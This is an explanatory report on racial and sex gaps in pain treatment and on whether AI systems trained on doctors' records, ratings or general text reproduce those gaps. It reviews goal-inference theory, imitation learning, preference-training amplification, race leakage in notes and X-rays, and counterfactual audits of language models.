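### Three standards from outside the charts

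To tell which decisions were wrong, a developer needs a standard other than the decisions themselves. Researchers have used written guidelines, patients' own reports and later harm.

The World Health Organization's guidelines for cancer pain match the strength of the drug to the severity of the pain. Researchers check this with the Pain Management Index, which compares the pain a patient reports with the potency of the prescribed drug (*Factors associated with adherence to guidelines in cancer pain management*). The score is negative if the drug is too weak, for example if someone in severe pain is prescribed only paracetamol. In the 1997 cancer study that Hoffman and colleagues cite, 35% of minority patients and 50% of other patients had prescriptions that met the guidelines, so raising the minority rate to 50% would still leave half of all patients undertreated.

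A later, larger study, described by MD Anderson, a cancer center in Texas, found better treatment overall but a similar inequality. Of 2,026 patients at risk of pain, 67% had adequate treatment. The odds of being undertreated at both the first assessment and the follow-up were about half as high for White patients as for minority patients. Of the 406 patients whom doctors undertreated at first, only 31% had appropriate treatment by the follow-up, so training data from the later visits would contain much the same error. The index can't test Kolodny's claim about White patients because it detects only drugs that are too weak.

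A patient's own pain rating can also serve as the standard. *When race matters* (2007), the source of figures that Hoffman and colleagues cite, found that primary care physicians underestimated pain in 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients. It concludes that they were twice as likely to underestimate Black patients' pain, which fits the ratio of the odds (about 1.8) better than the ratio of the percentages (1.4). This error, too, affects both groups. It occurs before any prescription, so a doctor who judges a patient's 7 to be a 5 may then choose the right drug for a 5.

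*Racial Disparities in Unmet Pain Treatment Preference* (Nguemeni Tiako, Engel-Rebitzer and colleagues, 2025) looked at later harm among patients who had come to six emergency departments with kidney stones or back pain and had told researchers which painkillers they preferred. Among Black patients, 21.8% wanted an opioid but went home without a prescription for one, compared with 15% of White patients. Ninety days later, all participants answered a 17-item questionnaire about signs of opioid misuse. Those with an unmet preference scored 2.2 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.2), after adjustment for race, age, sex and satisfaction with their treatment. A third of them scored 9 or more, compared with 17% of everyone else.

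By this standard, withholding the opioid looks like the error, the opposite of what the protection argument implies. Nguemeni Tiako and colleagues object that the argument is based only on prescriptions and leaves out opioids that people get from other sources. They suspect that some patients whose doctors refused them an opioid looked for one elsewhere.

The study's own evidence that opioid treatment leads to later misuse is suggestive at best. The trial randomly assigned patients to different ways of explaining opioid risks, not to opioid treatment, so those who went without opioids may have differed in other respects, although adjusting for patients' addiction risk at the start made little difference. The analysis covers only 735 of the 1,301 participants, and the questionnaire measures warning signs, including emotional problems, rather than addiction. UCLA Health's press release, *Black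 emergency department patients less likely to be treated with opioids*, goes beyond this evidence by presenting later misuse as a result of the treatment.

The claim that an unmet preference is especially harmful to Black patients is even weaker. When Nguemeni Tiako and colleagues let the effect vary only by race, it was 2.4 points larger for Black participants, with an interval from −3.4 to 8.3. The difference was statistically significant, at 5.5 points, only when the model also let the effect vary with satisfaction, and that figure applies to the least satisfied patients.

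### Can a system work out what doctors were aiming for?

Prescribing records contain none of these standards. A developer might hope to do without them by inferring doctors' goals from their decisions, then building a system that achieves those goals more reliably. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for making such inferences. Ideally, the system would learn that doctors want to relieve pain safely, detect that they fall short with some patients, and treat those patients better.

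Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone cannot support this inference. They describe a person using a policy, a reward function and a planner. The policy, π, is what the person does in every possible situation. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants by giving a value to each action in each situation. The planner, p, includes all of the person's biases and mistakes and turns wants into actions, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

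Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof is to take the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Any pattern of prescribing is therefore compatible with any goal. A doctor who leaves a patient in pain may be trying and failing to relieve it, or may be deliberately making the patient suffer. More charts would not help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows what the doctor would do in every case.

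This ignorance can lead the system to do much worse than it could have. Regret is how far a result falls short of the best achievable one, as judged by a particular reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use earlier work to show that whatever a system does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret possible for any policy. The system can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the doctor's behavior.

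Scientists face a similar problem, since many theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The main result of the paper is that this doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of a doctor's behavior has to contain enough information to reproduce π, so it can't be much shorter than π itself. But three absurd explanations are hardly any longer:

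- The doctor wants nothing and simply carries out π.
- The doctor wants to do exactly what π prescribes in every case, and plans perfectly.
- The doctor wants the opposite of everything in π, and always chooses the worst option by that measure.

A realistic explanation has to specify which biases the doctor has, how strong they are and when they apply, so it is probably longer than all three. Reversing both the goal and the planner turns a realistic explanation into its opposite and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. Simplicity is therefore no reason to favor a doctor who tries to relieve pain over one who tries to cause it but fails in a way that produces the same decisions.

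Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, because nobody has a formal definition of "realistic." The results also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but they would have to know the true explanation first.

### Four doctors with identical records

People can easily dismiss the absurd explanations. With pain treatment, the greater difficulty is that several believable explanations fit the same records.

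Imagine four doctors who each prescribe an opioid when v × s is at least 2 × r. Here s is how much pain the doctor thinks the patient is in, from 0 to 10, v is how much the doctor values each point of relief, and r is the doctor's estimate of the patient's addiction risk, in percent. When v is 1, each percentage point of risk counts as much as two points of pain. With White patients, all four doctors judge pain correctly, set v at 1 and estimate the risk at 3%, so they prescribe at a pain score of 6 or more. With Black patients, all four prescribe only at 8 or more, each for a different reason.

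| Doctor | Why the threshold is higher for Black patients | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Counts each point of their relief as 0.75 | Valuing everyone's relief equally |
| B | Thinks their pain is 2 points lower than it is | Relying on the patient's own pain score |
| C | Thinks their addiction risk is 4%, when it is 3% for everyone | Learning the true risk for Black patients |
| D | Knows their risk is 4%, but wrongly thinks it is 3% for White patients | Learning the true risk for White patients |

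All four doctors give an opioid to a White patient with a pain score of 7 and refuse one to a Black patient with the same score. Their records would match no matter how many patients they saw, and an AI trained to imitate them would learn the same thing from each. But showing doctor A the patient's pain score would change nothing, because A already knows it. Accurate risk figures would not help doctor B. Doctor D should give fewer opioids to White patients, so a hospital that got D to use the White threshold for everyone would make things worse.

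A system that tried to infer the doctors' goals could make a different mistake. If it assumed that doctor A's decisions accurately reflected doctor A's goals, it would conclude that relieving Black patients' pain matters less, and it might act on this more consistently than doctor A does.

Experts disagree about which of these doctors is typical. *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* raises the possibility that doctors don't recognize Black patients' pain in the first place, in contrast to explanations in which they recognize it but don't treat it. The false beliefs that Hoffman and colleagues studied would also produce doctors like B. In CancerNetwork's *Minorities Less Likely Than Whites to Receive Good Pain Care*, Dr. Pinderhughes, a geriatrician, takes the opposite view that physicians evaluate pain equally and the disparity arises when they prescribe. Kolodny's account has elements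 of A, C and D.

Ly used repeat visits to narrow down the explanations for the gap. If minority patients were prescribed fewer opioids because they ask for them less often, the gap should shrink over several visits, if those visits make it clearer to the doctor that the pain is severe or persistent. Instead, the gap grew. Among patients with five or more visits, doctors prescribed opioids to 35.5% of White patients and about 30% of Black patients. Ly suspects a lack of trust, which would make these doctors more like doctor C, and cites a survey in which doctors were less confident that non-White patients weren't trying to manipulate them, for example to obtain controlled drugs.

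This evidence is weaker than it looks for Black patients. They were about 14% less likely than White patients to get an opioid overall and 15% less likely after five visits, so the relative gap hardly changed. For Hispanic patients, it widened from 9% to 31%. Ly's argument also depends on an assumption about what doctors learn from repeat visits, which the prescribing data can't confirm.

### Which assumptions would be enough?

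One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that mistakes can make goals easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known goals and biases, and tested how well an algorithm could recover the goals. When the algorithm had the right model of the bias, most types of bias, at some strength, made the goals easier to recover than perfect rationality did. In one example, a rational driver behaves the same way whether they prefer high or low speeds, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed reveals the preference by starting to overtake on the wrong side.

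The same could happen with doctors. If a doctor gives an opioid to every patient with a pain score of 6 or more, the charts show the threshold but not how much more the doctor cares about a 10 than a 6. If the doctor sometimes forgets, and forgets less often when the pain is worse, the charts also show how much more the doctor cares about the worse pain.

But Chan and colleagues also found that treating a systematic bias as random error can be worse than ignoring the behavior and keeping one's initial assumptions. An algorithm that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed random error. This is encouraging for pain treatment, where researchers have some idea of the likely biases. However, the simulations worked because Chan and colleagues had chosen the biases themselves. With real doctors, somebody has to decide whether to model them as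 A, B, C or D, and there is no record of the doctors' true goals to check that decision against.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless either. People constantly judge each other's motives and mistakes and often agree, so they must share some assumptions they did not learn from behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number of them would be sufficient, given enough data.

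In their poker example, Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that his hand is better. Her goals are opposite in the two cases, but she makes the same move. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's confidence, if they interpreted the parts of it correctly.

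Hospitals could inspect some of a doctor's reasoning by asking for estimates of the patient's pain and addiction risk before each prescription. For a Black patient who reports pain of 7, doctor B would write down pain of 5, and doctor C would write down an addiction risk of 4%. Doctor A would give the same estimates for Black and White patients and still treat them differently. This method depends on doctors reporting their estimates honestly. Ordinary charts seldom include such estimates.

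The case for calling the treatment gap an error rests mostly on two normative assumptions. One is that a one-point drop in pain matters equally whoever gets it. The other is that a patient's report is the best available evidence of their pain, whatever their race. Developers can't derive either from prescribing data, but both are modest. The International Association for the Study of Pain already holds that others should respect a person's report of pain, and few doctors would openly defend valuing one race's relief less. Given these assumptions, if doctors treat Black and White patients differently when their pain scores, risks and wishes are the same, some patients are getting the wrong treatment. An AI system should then correct for doctor A's unequal weights rather than adopt them.

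These assumptions still don't determine which group's treatment is wrong. Whether a doctor is more like C or D depends on the true risk of addiction, which researchers can learn only by following patients over time. The rule that one percentage point of risk is worth two points of pain is a value judgment on which reasonable doctors could differ. So the developer can use fairly weak assumptions to show that there is an error, but needs an outside standard to know whether to raise one group's prescribing or lower the other's.

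### Inferring goals from intensive care records

In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) tried to infer clinicians' goals from their treatment decisions. They used records from a Boston hospital's intensive care units, covering 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their algorithm first inferred the goals that best explained the clinicians' decisions. It then scored how far each patient's treatment fell short of those goals, discarded the worst-scoring half, and inferred the goals again from the rest.

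Among patients with low blood pressure, Black patients would apparently gain more than White patients from the treatment that most clinicians favored. The difference was statistically significant (P = 0.026) but tiny, at about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The introduction reports a racial difference for sepsis instead, but the results show none. Deaths in the hospital were unrelated to whether the algorithm discarded a patient's treatment. Bovenzi and colleagues reply that death is only one measure of outcome, but without a link to deaths, there is little outside evidence that the discarded treatments were worse.

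Their method makes its own normative assumption that clinicians are usually right and that those who depart from the consensus are wrong. This is reasonable if the errors are random, but it fails if most clinicians share a bias. *Racial Differences in Opiate Administration for Pain Relief* covers 17 emergency physicians who had each treated more than 25 patients with back pain. Sixteen of them gave opiates more often to White patients than to Black patients, and the average gap across all 17 was 21 percentage points. Two physicians were statistical outliers, including the only one who gave opiates more often to Black patients. An algorithm that learned from the consensus would probably discard that physician's decisions and keep those of 15 who favored White patients.

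## What does an AI learn when it imitates experts who share a bias?

A developer can train a model to imitate doctors without working out what the doctors are aiming for. The model will lose some of the doctors' errors, keep others and make a few worse. The outcome for each error depends on whether it is noise or shared bias, and on how the developer turns the model's predictions into recommendations.

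### Decisions, labels and ratings

Developers can train a model on old charts to estimate the probability that the doctor gave a painkiller. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities fit the recorded decisions. Suppose its only input is whether a patient with a broken bone is Black or White. For the 2,000 patients treated at the Atlanta rates, the best-fitting probabilities are 74% for White patients and 57% for Black patients.

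Developers can also ask experts to label cases for training, for example by estimating each patient's pain from 0 to 10. If training penalizes the square of the model's error, the model does best by predicting the average estimate experts would give for such a patient.

Experts can also rate a language model's answers, as in ClinAlign. Developers commonly use such ratings to train a reward model, a second model whose scores guide the language model's further training.

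None of these methods uses the patient's actual pain or later health. An answer counts as right if experts gave it or liked it.

### Averaging removes noise but not bias

A simple model of a doctor's estimate separates the two kinds of error:

estimate = true pain − b + noise

Here b is the number of points by which doctors typically underestimate pain in the patient's group. The noise averages zero and has variance σ². If k doctors make independent errors, the noise in their average has variance σ²/k, but the average is still too low by b.

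Doctor B, from the earlier example of four doctors, judges White patients' pain correctly, underestimates Black patients' pain by 2 points, and prescribes an opioid if the estimate is 6 or more. Suppose every doctor is like B, except that their estimates also contain normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. The table shows what happens to patients whose true pain is 7. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, √(b² + σ²/k).

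| Doctors averaged | Typical error, White patients | Typical error, Black patients | White patients given an opioid | Black patients given an opioid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 69% | 31% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 84% | 16% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 98% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 2.0 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% |

Averaging makes the estimates more accurate for both groups, but it widens the treatment gap from 38 percentage points to almost 100. With a single doctor, some Black patients get an opioid because the doctor happens to guess high, and averaging removes those high guesses. Training on more labels has the same effect, because the model's prediction gets closer to the true pain minus b.

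### Models that outperform their experts

The best argument for imitation is that a model of an expert can be more accurate than the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, showed this with 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the psychologist's judgments from the scores, without using the patients' real diagnoses. When both were compared with the diagnoses of all 861 patients, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it copied in 25 of 29 cases. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas.

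People get tired, bored and distracted, so they judge the same case differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same answer. In Goldberg's analysis, the accuracy of a psychologist's formula is G × R, where R is the accuracy of the best possible linear formula and G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. G averaged 0.68 and R was 0.46, so the average accuracy was 0.31. Copying a psychologist removes the inconsistency but doesn't change G. If all the psychologists give one score too much weight, all 29 formulas will too. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's earlier warning that a model of several judges will keep their "common misconceptions."

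Averaging all 29 psychologists' judgments raised the correlation to 0.35, and fitting a formula to that average did not raise it further (0.33). A formula fitted to the real diagnoses reached 0.46. Since averaging 29 people's judgments removes most of the noise, much of the remaining difference probably came from mistakes the psychologists shared.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared judges with models fitted to their judgments in five sets of data, including Goldberg's, and the models did better in all five. But formulas with random weights did about as well as these models, provided each weight had the right sign, and equal weights usually did better still. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with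 Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that used the features the doctors had recorded did.

Dawes's results are less encouraging for pain treatment. He measured accuracy by correlation, which stays the same if every estimate is 2 points too low, so his comparisons could not have shown whether doctors undertreat everyone. The random weights also worked only because somebody had already chosen the right variables and signs. Doctors who give less relief to Black patients with the same pain are in effect giving weight to race, which should have none, and a model of those doctors will copy that weight.

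Newer research finds much the same with language models. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that a model trained on an expert who is usually right but sometimes answers at random can outperform the expert, but only if the model nearly always gives its most probable answer (low-temperature sampling). In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on text from simulated experts who each knew only some of the facts about a fictional world. When each of 100 experts was right about only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right. The experts' mistakes were random, so they agreed on the correct answer more often than on any particular wrong one.

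Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people often share misconceptions, but show that a model can still do better than its sources if people write mostly about what they know, because then most of the text on each topic comes from those who understand it. For pain treatment, this would require doctors who treat Black patients well to write most of the records of Black patients. That seems unlikely where nearly all doctors share a bias, like the 16 of 17 emergency physicians who gave opiates more often to White patients.

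### What happens when the majority decides

A decision-support system has to turn a probability into a recommendation. If it recommended painkillers at random in proportion to the doctors' rates, it would recommend them for 740 of the 1,000 White patients with broken bones and 570 of the 1,000 Black patients. If it always recommended the more likely decision, it would recommend them for all 2,000, because 74% and 57% are both above half. Imitation works very well under this second rule, because most doctors in the example treat both groups correctly and the system doesn't reproduce the exceptions.

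The same rule greatly widens the gap between men and women treated for abdominal pain. Chen and colleagues found that 56% of men and 45% of women got opioids. A system that follows the majority for each sex would give opioids to every man and no women, increasing the gap from 11 percentage points to 100.

In ordinary testing, this system would score higher than one that prescribed at random at the doctors' rates. Its recommendations match the doctors' decisions for 560 men and 550 women, or 1,110 of the 2,000 patients, while the random system would match about 1,012. A developer who chose the system that better predicted the doctors' decisions would therefore choose the more unequal one.

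A panel of doctors gives a less extreme result. Suppose 11 doctors vote independently on each patient, and each has a 56% chance of voting to give any man an opioid and a 45% chance for any woman. A majority would vote to give an opioid to 65.9% of men and 36.7% of women, so the gap grows from 11 points to about 29. For broken bones, a panel of 11 would give a painkiller to 95.9% of White patients and 68.3% of Black patients, which widens the gap from 17 points to about 28. The gap closes only with much larger panels. With 101 doctors, nearly all White patients and about 92% of Black patients would get a painkiller.

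These calculations treat everyone in a group as identical and all disagreement between doctors as noise. A real model would also use pain scores and diagnoses, so it would not treat all women alike. If all doctors agreed on which 56% of men and 45% of women should get an opioid, a vote would leave the gap at 11 points. Real cases presumably fall between these two extremes, so voting would widen the gap by less than calculated.

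### Ratings can exaggerate a small majority

Training on ratings can have a similar effect. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, analyzed the standard methods. These include a penalty, with strength β, that keeps the model close to how it behaved before this stage of training. They proved that if a share p of raters prefers an answer, the fully trained model gives that answer with a probability proportional to

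(starting probability) × p^(1/β)

Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the formula raises the raters' preferences to the tenth power. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that started out equally likely, the model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

Suppose that 56% of physicians prefer the answer recommending an opioid when the patient is a man, and 45% prefer it when the patient is a woman. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, training with the penalty weight β at 0.1 leads it to recommend the opioid to 92% of men and 12% of women. With β at 0.01, it recommends the opioid to almost all men and almost no women. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that without any penalty, even a preference of 51% to 49% leads the model to give only the majority's answer. Real training may stop well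 short of these theoretical results.

Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts so that developers can make the model's answers match the raters' preferences more closely. This makes sense for political questions, where the minority's view may deserve consideration. For pain treatment, an exact match would only restore the doctors' own rates of 56% and 45%. Slocum and colleagues also note that favoring the majority can help when raters disagree because of random error, as in the fracture example.

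### Hiding the patient's group

A common remedy for bias is to remove race or sex from the model's inputs. Without race, the model in the fracture example can't distinguish between any of the 2,000 patients. Doctors treated 1,310 of them, so it predicts a painkiller for 65.5% of each group. If it recommends painkillers at that rate, White patients lose 85 treatments and Black patients gain 85. The groups are now treated equally, but 690 patients go without a painkiller, the same number as before.

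If the model instead follows the majority, hiding patients' sex from it makes the opioid decision depend on the proportion of women in the data rather than on how much pain the patients are in. With equal numbers of men and women, doctors prescribed opioids to 50.5% of patients overall, so the model prescribes them to everyone. If 60% of the patients were women, the overall rate would be 49.4%, and the model would prescribe them to nobody.

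Hiding race also fails if other information reveals it. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed explicit mentions of race from nursing notes at hospitals in Boston and New York, then trained models to predict whether each patient was Black or White. The best model had an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. AUC here is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen White patient, so guessing scores 0.5. When 42 physicians each read ten of the Boston notes, they identified the patient's race correctly only 54% of the time.

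Some clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease, which is more common among Black patients. Others reflected what nurses chose to write. "Pale," "bruising" and "husband" predicted that a patient was White, and "husband" appeared more often in White patients' notes even when only married women were compared. With the 25 most predictive words for each race removed, the AUC in Boston was still 0.73. A doctor who checked the words the model relied on would be unlikely to notice that an ordinary word was standing in for race.

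Adam and colleagues then tested whether such clues would lead to biased treatment. They took real notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients, randomly gave half of the patients an imaginary condition such as acute pain, and simulated doctors who treated it more often in White patients. When the simulated doctors' treatment gap was 30 percentage points, a model trained on the notes without explicit mentions of race still had a gap of nearly 10 points. When the doctors' gap was 10 points, the model's was 3. Hiding race removed about two-thirds of the gap. Adam and colleagues suggest that the gap shrank because the models could not predict race perfectly, so a model that predicted it better might preserve more of the bias.

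Medical images reveal race too. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained models that identified Black patients from chest X-rays with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. The AUC was 0.91 for hand X-rays, which are closer to the images a fracture system would use. Radiologists can't identify race from these images, and body mass index and the diseases present explained little of the models' accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues also froze a model trained only to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal representation of each image. This layer reached an AUC of 0.86, so the disease model had picked up information about race without being trained to.

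But a model may contain such information without using it, as Sutariya and Petersen (2026) point out in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*. They cite research in which racial gaps in X-ray diagnosis tended to disappear after adjustment for age, sex and disease. In their own carefully trained disease model, information about race was much weaker, with an AUC of 0.64. Cropping the images to the lungs reduced the AUC from 0.62 to 0.59 on X-rays from another hospital, with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy, but made no difference at the original hospital.

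There is more reason to worry about a model that imitates treatment decisions than about one that reads X-rays. If race has no bearing on whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, using race won't help a model find pneumonia. But if doctors treat Black patients differently, race helps predict what doctors do, so training will push the model to use any clue to a patient's race. Having a language model rewrite the notes first may not remove these clues. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could predict patients' race better than chance from AI-written clinical summaries, even though the summaries rarely mentioned race.

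### Changing only the labels

If the labels are the problem, changing them should change what the model learns. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues tested this in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025). They used MedCalc-Bench, a set of about 11,000 questions in which a model reads a patient's case and calculates a medical risk score. The original answers came partly from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Ye and colleagues had a newer model recalculate them and concluded that at least 27% of the answers in the test set were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. Some errors were systematic. For example, a faulty script counted one item twice when adding up a score for patients' level of consciousness.

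Ye and colleagues then trained two copies of a small language model by reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that matched the label. One copy trained on the original labels and the other on the recalculated ones, with everything else the same. They tested both on 50 cases that physicians had worked out themselves. Accuracy rose from 28% to 38.4% with the original labels and from 28% to 51.9% with the recalculated ones.

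The 50 cases exaggerate the difference, because Ye and colleagues selected them from those where the old and new labels disagreed most. On all 887 test cases with new labels, the accuracies were 62.6% and 71.4%, but these were measured against the new labels. The faulty labels came from software, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about doctors' biases. But training would reward agreement with a doctor's biased label in the same way.

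Bad labels also distort testing. Leading models scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower against the original labels than against the corrected ones. Similarly, a system that treated Black patients' pain correctly would lose points on cases where the doctors in the test data had treated it incorrectly. Ye and colleagues produced each corrected label by having five copies of one model vote, and they acknowledge that the vote would miss any mistake the copies shared.

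### Copying where experts look

Imitating experts can also make a model fairer. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interplay of Human-AI Alignment, Fairness, and Performance Trade-offs*, trained models to find three kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays. Besides the diagnosis, they gave the models annotations showing which part of the image a radiologist would use, and penalized them for focusing elsewhere. They varied how much of the training data had this guidance and measured the accuracy gaps between men and women and between younger and older patients. These gaps generally narrowed as the share of guided data rose to 75%, then widened again at 100%. Luo and colleagues think full guidance constrained the model too much, and warn that too much guidance can also reduce performance.

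The evidence for this is fairly weak. Luo and colleagues say that guidance improved fairness in 27 of 30 comparisons, but their main table contains only 24 fairness gaps, and 18 of them shrank. One reviewer noted that the paper does not discuss whether the differences are statistically significant. Guidance toward random parts of the image also narrowed the gaps, and another reviewer pointed out that this may simply have made the model worse for everyone. Luo and colleagues did not examine race or treatment.

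Still, this kind of imitation could plausibly help. A radiologist's marks can steer a model away from irrelevant image features that are more common in one group. The marks draw on what Dawes thought experts do best, which is knowing what to look for. In pain treatment, a developer could similarly ask doctors which facts should affect the choice of painkiller, without training the model on which patients they gave painkillers to.

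## Do language models reproduce the pain-treatment gap?

A hospital that wants advice on painkillers can ask a general-purpose language model instead of training one on its own charts. The general-purpose model's training text includes medical journals, textbooks and online discussions. Some of that text recommends good treatment for everyone, some condemns the gap in pain relief, and some repeats false beliefs about Black patients. Nobody can predict from this mixture what a model will recommend for a particular patient, so researchers test the models' answers.

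### How a counterfactual audit works

A counterfactual audit gives a model the same kind of test that the written-case experiments gave clinicians. Researchers change only the patient's stated identity in a case and compare the model's answers. For example, they might describe a 38-year-old with sudden pain in the left side, vomiting and blood in the urine, who is a White man in one version and a Black woman in another. They ask the model each time how bad the pain is and whether to give an opioid.

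But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model recommends an opioid for this case in 70% of runs, whoever the patient is. If researchers ask twice, the two answers will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Researchers who asked once about a White man and once about a Black woman could easily mistake a difference between the answers for bias.

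Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, call this background variation the noise floor and measured it for every model they tested. One model, Ministral 3, gave different pain ratings in 35% of pairs of runs with identical prompts. They also cite a study in which a clinical AI agent made different decisions in 8.7% of such pairs overall, but in 17.9% when the decision concerned caution with controlled substances, which include opioids.

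Counting changed answers is a poor way to find bias, even when researchers know how often answers change by chance. If the model recommended an opioid to 70% of White men and 60% of Black women, its answers would differ in 46% of pairs, barely more than the 42% expected from chance. Researchers should instead compare how often the model recommends the opioid to each group. They would need about 350 independent runs for each patient to have an 80% chance of detecting this 10-point gap.

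Audits also make many comparisons at once, and some will look significant by chance. Statistical corrections deal with this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

*Q-Pain* (Logé, Dadey and colleagues, 2021) was the first set of test cases for checking whether language models reproduce the pain-treatment gap. It contains 55 short cases covering acute and chronic pain, with and without cancer, and pain after surgery. A clinician wrote 50 of them so that the right answer was to offer an opioid, because a model can only undertreat someone who needs treatment. The other five were examples that showed the models what an answer looks like.

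Logé and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models. To avoid run-to-run variation, they read the probabilities that the models assigned to "Yes" and "No" instead of sampling answers. On average, GPT-3 gave a 26.6% probability of refusing an opioid to Black women and 24.8% to White men. Of the 28 comparisons between groups defined by race and sex, 13 remained significant after correction.

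The paper describes Black women as 7% more likely to be refused than White men, but the gap is only 1.8 percentage points. GPT-3 never gave "No" a probability above 50%, so if it had always given its more likely answer, it would have offered every patient an opioid and there would have been no gap. GPT-2 showed a different pattern, mostly disadvantaging Asian men, so the two models did not simply share one bias inherited from doctors.

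Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, asked four chatbots about the kinds of false belief found among medical trainees. Companies had trained these chatbots to be helpful and avoid offensive answers. All four gave false information about differences in skin thickness between Black and White people. GPT-4 correctly answered in every run that there was no difference in pain thresholds, while Anthropic's Claude sometimes claimed a biological one.

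### Two studies of GPT-4 and Gemini

In *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations*, Young, Enichen and colleagues (2024) took the cases of 40 real patients with abdominal pain, back pain, headache, or muscle or joint pain. They rewrote each case for every combination of six racial or ethnic groups and two sexes, making 480 cases, and asked GPT-4 and Google's Gemini to rate the pain and recommend treatment. Race and sex made no difference to the recommendations.

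Pain ratings and opioid recommendations differed by model. According to Mass General Brigham's press release, *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences*, GPT-4 most often rated the pain "severe" and Gemini "moderate." (The paper's abstract reverses these ratings, but its odds ratio of 0.57 fits the press release.) Yet Gemini's odds of recommending a strong opioid were about twice GPT-4's.

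Young and colleagues suggest that language models could help doctors treat patients equitably. But Young and Matthews, a separate team, point out that the study did not measure how much each model's answers varied by chance. Without that measurement, nobody knows how large a treatment gap the study could have missed.

In *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, Deb and Rodman (2024) used GPT-4 and Gemini Pro to repeat an experiment that Hoffman and colleagues had run on 222 medical trainees. Each model received the age, sex and year of training of a real trainee, rated the pain of one Black and one White patient, and judged the same statements about biology as the trainees had. Gemini Pro endorsed 24% of the false statements, compared with 12% for the trainees and 9% for GPT-4.

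Neither the models nor the trainees rated Black patients' pain significantly lower overall. However, false beliefs were associated with lower ratings for Black patients (odds ratio for a high rating 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.64). Deb and Rodman conclude that language models with false beliefs underestimate Black patients' pain.

That conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because the analysis pools the models with the human trainees from 2016, whose answers already showed this pattern. The published table doesn't show whether the models have it on their own. When Deb and Rodman looked at each model separately, none of the differences were significant. In *All Too Human*, a press release from Rodman's hospital, Mitchell (2024) states that humans and AI alike underassessed Black patients' pain "across the board," which contradicts the paper.

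### More opioids for patients whom the models distrust

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Pain Management*, ran a much larger audit. Ten models answered ten questions about each of 1,000 cases of acute pain, half of them in patients with cancer. Every case had 34 versions. One called the person only "patient," and the others added labels for characteristics such as race, gender identity, sexual orientation, income or housing. This produced 3.4 million answers.

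The models recommended opioids for 37.7% of unlabeled patients with non-cancer pain. Among labeled groups, the rate ranged from 35.7% for middle-income patients to 41.0% for Black homeless patients. For patients with cancer, the rate was 79.5% without a label, and labeled groups ranged from 77.2% for non-binary patients to 84.8% for Black homeless patients. The abstract mentions rates above 90%, but none of the pooled figures are that high. Leyfman's *Socio-Demographic Gaps in Pain Management Guided by Large Language Models* summarizes the published version of the study, which has the same main findings.

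Housing mattered much more than race. For pain without cancer, the odds of an opioid recommendation were 1.73 times as high for Black homeless patients as for unlabeled patients, and 1.61 times as high for White homeless patients. The other clear increases for Black patients also involved a second label, such as gay or lesbian. Any effect of race was the opposite of the usual pattern among doctors.

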